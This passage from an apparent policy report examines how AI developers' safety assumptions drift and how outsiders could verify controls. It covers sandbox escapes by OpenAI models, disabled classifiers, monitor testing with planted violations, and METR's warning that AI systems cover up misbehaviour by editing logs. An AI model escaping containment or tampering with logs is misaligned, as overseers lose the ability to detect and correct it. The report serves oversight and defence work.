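The results depend heavily on the 2% monthly failure rate. At 0.5%, the chance that at least one assumption has failed after six months would be about 45%, which is much lower but still too high for anyone to assume that the whole list is true.

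The model's premise that assumptions fail independently is its weaker part. At OpenAI, the isolation and the limited monitoring depended on the same estimate of what the models could do. When assumptions share a basis like this, it is less likely that any has failed, but more of them fail at once. If all 20 could only fail together, the chance of any failure in six months would be only 11%, but a failure would make all 20 false. A new and much more capable AI model could have roughly this effect on assumptions about containment.

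The calculation also doesn't give the chance of an accident. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months without any sign of serious misuse. But if a developer had listed only assumptions whose failure would overturn a safety claim, each failure would have removed the support for at least one claim.

### Ways to catch drift

RAND's assumption-based planning uses signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption may be failing. For the assumption "the model can't break out of the sandbox", a signpost could be a new model getting a higher hacking score than the model staff last used to test the sandbox. Staff would then test the sandbox again before relying on it.

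A signpost is useful only if its measurement is reliable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning they no longer measure improvements in its models. A signpost based on one of them would not change as the model improved, so staff would need to replace a test once models approach its maximum score.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built on the RAND method with what she calls leading indicators. Companies often measure safety with general numbers, such as the number of minor incidents. Leveson instead derives each indicator from an assumption in the hazard analysis of the particular system, and wants someone to be responsible for checking it and acting on the result. Her approach takes more work than having a planning team choose signposts, but the hazard analysis gives staff a systematic way to find the assumptions.

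Dynamic safety cases connect a safety argument to current data. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed them in 2015 for systems whose safety can't be settled once, before operation begins, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI. If a claim depends on classifiers covering all outside traffic, the safety case could record the actual coverage each day and alert staff when it falls. This works well for coverage and network settings, but much less well for a claim that a model has no hidden goals, because there is no reliable way to measure them.

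Common Criteria has a more bureaucratic procedure for keeping certificates up to date. When a vendor changes a certified product, it analyses how the change affects security. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Vendors can also have an unchanged product reassessed against newer attacks, and certificates now generally expire after five years.

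This procedure deals mainly with changes to the product, and would not detect that a customer had stopped locking the room where it keeps a router. An AI developer could still borrow the distinction between minor and major changes, and treat a new model, tool or group of users as a major change that requires staff to recheck the relevant assumptions. However, five years would be far too long for an AI model.

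Anthropic's remedy is to promise that it will keep to the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy deviations. The policy also allows for improvement. Anthropic says the "specifics may change" in its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, but promises to keep them at least as robust and publish updates in its Risk Reports.

This clause has led to, or at least coincided with, some unusually frank reporting. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he came to think that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information that it didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. But a company can report only the deviations it has noticed, and it may report them late. Anthropic discovered the contractor problem in April but described it in a report published on 14 August, so readers of the February report relied on a claim for months after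 Anthropic knew it was false.

The remedies would probably have performed quite differently in the two main cases of 2026:

| Remedy | OpenAI's escaped models | Anthropic's contractor filters |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's signposts | Could have prompted a new test of the sandbox, if hacking scores were a signpost | Would have helped only if someone had listed classifier coverage |
| Leveson's leading indicators | Could have done the same, with someone responsible for acting | More likely to help, since a hazard analysis should cover every route to a model |
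| Dynamic safety case | Would have depended on a good measure of hacking ability | Could have raised an alarm quickly, if missing logs also counted as a warning |
| Common Criteria maintenance | Could have required a recheck for each new model | Might have required one when contractors gained access |
| Reporting deviations | Little help, because OpenAI didn't know that it had underestimated the model | Told the public, but only after someone found the problem |

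No single method covers every cause of drift. Automatic checks suit network settings and filters because they take little effort and can run every day. A new model should trigger a fresh test of containment and monitoring, even if none is scheduled. When the text changes, a person needs to compare the old requirement with the new one. Outside reviewers might also notice drift, although *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, is based solely on the report itself.

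Slow changes are the hardest to catch. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three safety engineering methods to a generic AI developer reconstructed from published frameworks and other public documents. They found detailed descriptions of controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but no description of who writes the rules those controls apply. Reviewers check each change to the code individually, so a long series of small exceptions could leave a sandbox far more permissive than anyone intended, even if every exception looked reasonable.

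To catch this, someone has to regularly compare the current rules with the original ones. For a sandbox, that might mean listing every exception staff have granted since the last full test and asking whether they would approve them all together today.

That person also needs the power to act. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. They caution that companies may have such people and not disclose them. If a company has no such person, its staff could discover that an assumption has failed and still have to keep the model running while they look for someone who can stop it.

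## Who could check a declaration

A developer can write "enforced" beside a control that enforces nothing. Readers would have no way to tell, and the labels might make them trust the framework more than they should. Similarly, when the British banks' trade association called a PIN terminal "evaluated" but refused to name the evaluator, outsiders could not check the claim. On this view, labels are of little use unless someone other than the developer can test them.

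Even an untested label gives people something definite to hold the developer to. Staff are best placed to do this. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It also lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the official in charge of the policy. If an engineer reads "classifiers block all outside traffic: enforced" and knows that contractors are exempt, she has a specific error to report. A journalist could ask the company about the same sentence, and a court can deal with a false statement more easily than a vague one.

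A whistleblower can report a false declaration only if they know it is false. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online in 2026, so no whistleblower could have reported it without someone first testing the connection.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Labels would supply some of these claims, at least for simple matters such as whether a machine is online. They would help much less with whether a model might try to undermine human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure that. Still, an auditor can't do much with a sentence that could mean four different things, so it makes sense to start labelling before auditing is ready.

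### Evidence for each kind of statement

An outsider would need different evidence for each kind, and the developer could publish only some of it.

| Kind | Evidence an outsider needs | What the developer could publish | What needs confidential access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced control | A test of the mechanism, by someone trying to get past it | Who tested it, when, with which model, and whether it held | The configuration, and any way through that staff haven't fixed |
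| Monitored control | Planted violations, and records of real alerts and responses | The share caught and the typical response time | The planted scenarios and the alert records |
| Aspirational measure | A dated milestone, with a test of success set in advance | Nearly all of it | Details that would expose a current weakness |
| Unenforced assumption | Records of past incidents, and samples from the work that relies on the assumption | The assumption, the date of the last check and the number of failures | Transcripts, contracts and partners' network settings |

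For an enforced control, the tester should choose the date and try every route to the model. Anyone with an account can send a forbidden request to a public chatbot and see whether the classifier blocks it. No outsider could have run this test on the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's filters were off, so an outside tester would add most by testing the internal routes.

A monitored control needs surprise tests, in which the people on call don't know that the violation was planted. The number of planted violations also matters. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of violations, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch 20 in a row about one time in twenty. If it catches 100 out of 100, the upper limit is 3%. These figures apply only to violations like the planted ones, and a capable model might do something the tester didn't think of.

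Outsiders have already done some of this checking. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in a March 2026 test, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had made monitoring compulsory for much of its riskiest work only two months earlier, so the label "monitored" would have been accurate even though outsiders could still get around the system.

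An auditor who reads the alert log also needs to know whether the model could have edited it. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Assumptions are the hardest to check by sampling. If six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review had reached real systems, an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Random samples are good for finding common failures, but to find rare ones the auditor has to search everything for signs of trouble, as Anthropic eventually did. It's usually better to test the assumed condition directly, because a test can reveal an open connection before any model has used it.

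Confidential access has risks too, since every evaluator who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. For some checks, the evaluator could avoid this risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only the results.

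### When Anthropic has to let reviewers in

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are both met:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", which means that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions.

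Anthropic decides whether each condition applies. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company's mission) makes that decision for redactions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should next time.

The first condition is already in dispute. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the part of the threshold concerning a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that the company has already crossed it. If she is right, a significantly redacted report on those models would need a full review, but that requirement doesn't apply until Anthropic agrees.

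The terms of a full review are fairly good. Reviewers get a report with only legally necessary redactions, and they have to judge whether those redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Subject to confidentiality rules, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, which removes one of the conflicts that critics saw in Common Criteria laboratories, but the company still selects them, with the Trust's approval.

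About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking whether the classifiers described in the report were switched on.

A list of assumptions could make this review much more useful. If an entry requires the head of cyber evaluations to check every machine's connection before each test, the reviewer can count the missed checks in the log without judging how dangerous the model is.

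### What the completed reviews found

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, although apparently none was required under the policy's two conditions. The most critical review covered the February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly broad questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

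This is a good argument for outside review. An ordinary reader of the February report could not have found the miscounted answer, and might have put more weight on the survey than it deserved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also gives some idea of the access such work requires. METR drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier report.

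The review of the August report's section on misalignment was much lighter. Anthropic could veto its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. They expected future terms to be different. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

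The new access produced a deeper but not very transparent assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

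*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what a redaction removed from the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the speedup was to an important threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

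Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Evidence about safeguards should be easier to publish than evidence about research speed, since a rival gains very little from learning that a firewall passed its test.

All this depends heavily on one nonprofit, METR, and one unusually open company, although METR has also looked at others. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers. These reviews mostly assess whether a developer's conclusion about risk is right. None was designed to label a framework's safeguards by what upholds them, though the three-week attacks on monitoring came closest to testing such a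 label.

### Auditors by the end of December

In December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. Their pledges put dates on a voluntary accord from September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
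|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, take on an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors and doesn't require companies to classify their safeguards, though it could lead them to do so, since a roadmap for controls has to separate those that exist from those that are planned. The minimum standards matter more, because their wording determines what an auditor can check. An auditor can test whether "a barrier blocks outgoing connections", but if the standard is "appropriate containment", the auditor will probably end up checking that a document about containment exists.

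Each company sets its own internal standards, so companies with the vaguest standards may have the easiest audits. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they at least have a chance to object to wording they couldn't test.

Legislation could go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

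### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission has legal powers, whereas the White House's schedule is voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

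The Commission could use these powers to check part of the classification. Using the Model Reports that developers send under the EU's Code of Practice, it could ask whether a safeguard listed as in place exists, or whether any of the conditions that would undo the developer's justification has been met. But the Code doesn't distinguish a control that blocks an action from one that only detects it, so a developer could truthfully describe either as "implemented".

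It's less clear whether the Commission's powers cover a company's internal tests, where the worst failures of 2026 happened. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect the safeguards on a released model but not the sandbox where the developer tested it before release.

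### The Roadmap's record

Aspirational measures are the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can compare a dated goal with what happened. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its *Previous goals* preserves the goals' original wording, often with a statement of how confident the company was. Most of these goals date from February 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
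|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Met on 29 March, but Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Plan a prototype of highly isolated research systems | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met |
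| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Met by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October, with some parts less thorough than planned |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The last and most impressive result comes from Anthropic, which compared an automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had set the test in advance, as a good milestone requires, but it also graded the result and had not yet published the detailed account when it announced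 the success.

Anthropic had also set a goal of checking a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely, which may well have been sensible. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't tested its alignment arguments as extensively as it had intended. If it hadn't published the goal, people outside the company might never have learned about either decision.

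Anthropic believes that publishing aspirations makes companies carry them out, and calls the Roadmap a "forcing function". The record is consistent with that belief but can't establish it, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without the Roadmap. The company chose the goals itself and expected to meet most of them. Some of the goals described work it was already doing, and it had strong reasons to look for jailbreaks anyway. The security incidents of 2026 would also have pushed it to improve, whatever it had published in February.

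Anthropic's decisions are mixed evidence on whether publishing a goal adds pressure to pursue it. The company declined to set a second public goal on data retention because it thought internal processes would provide enough pressure. When it delayed the isolated-systems project, it moved the resources to another published goal, general improvements in security. Publication might have protected that work from commercial priorities, or the company might have made the same choice if the goal had been private.

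An evaluator with employee-like access could better test whether publishing goals helps Anthropic meet them by comparing published goals with internal ones that Anthropic considered equally difficult. If staff met the published goals more often, that would be moderately good evidence that publication helps, though Anthropic may tend to publish the goals it already cares about most.
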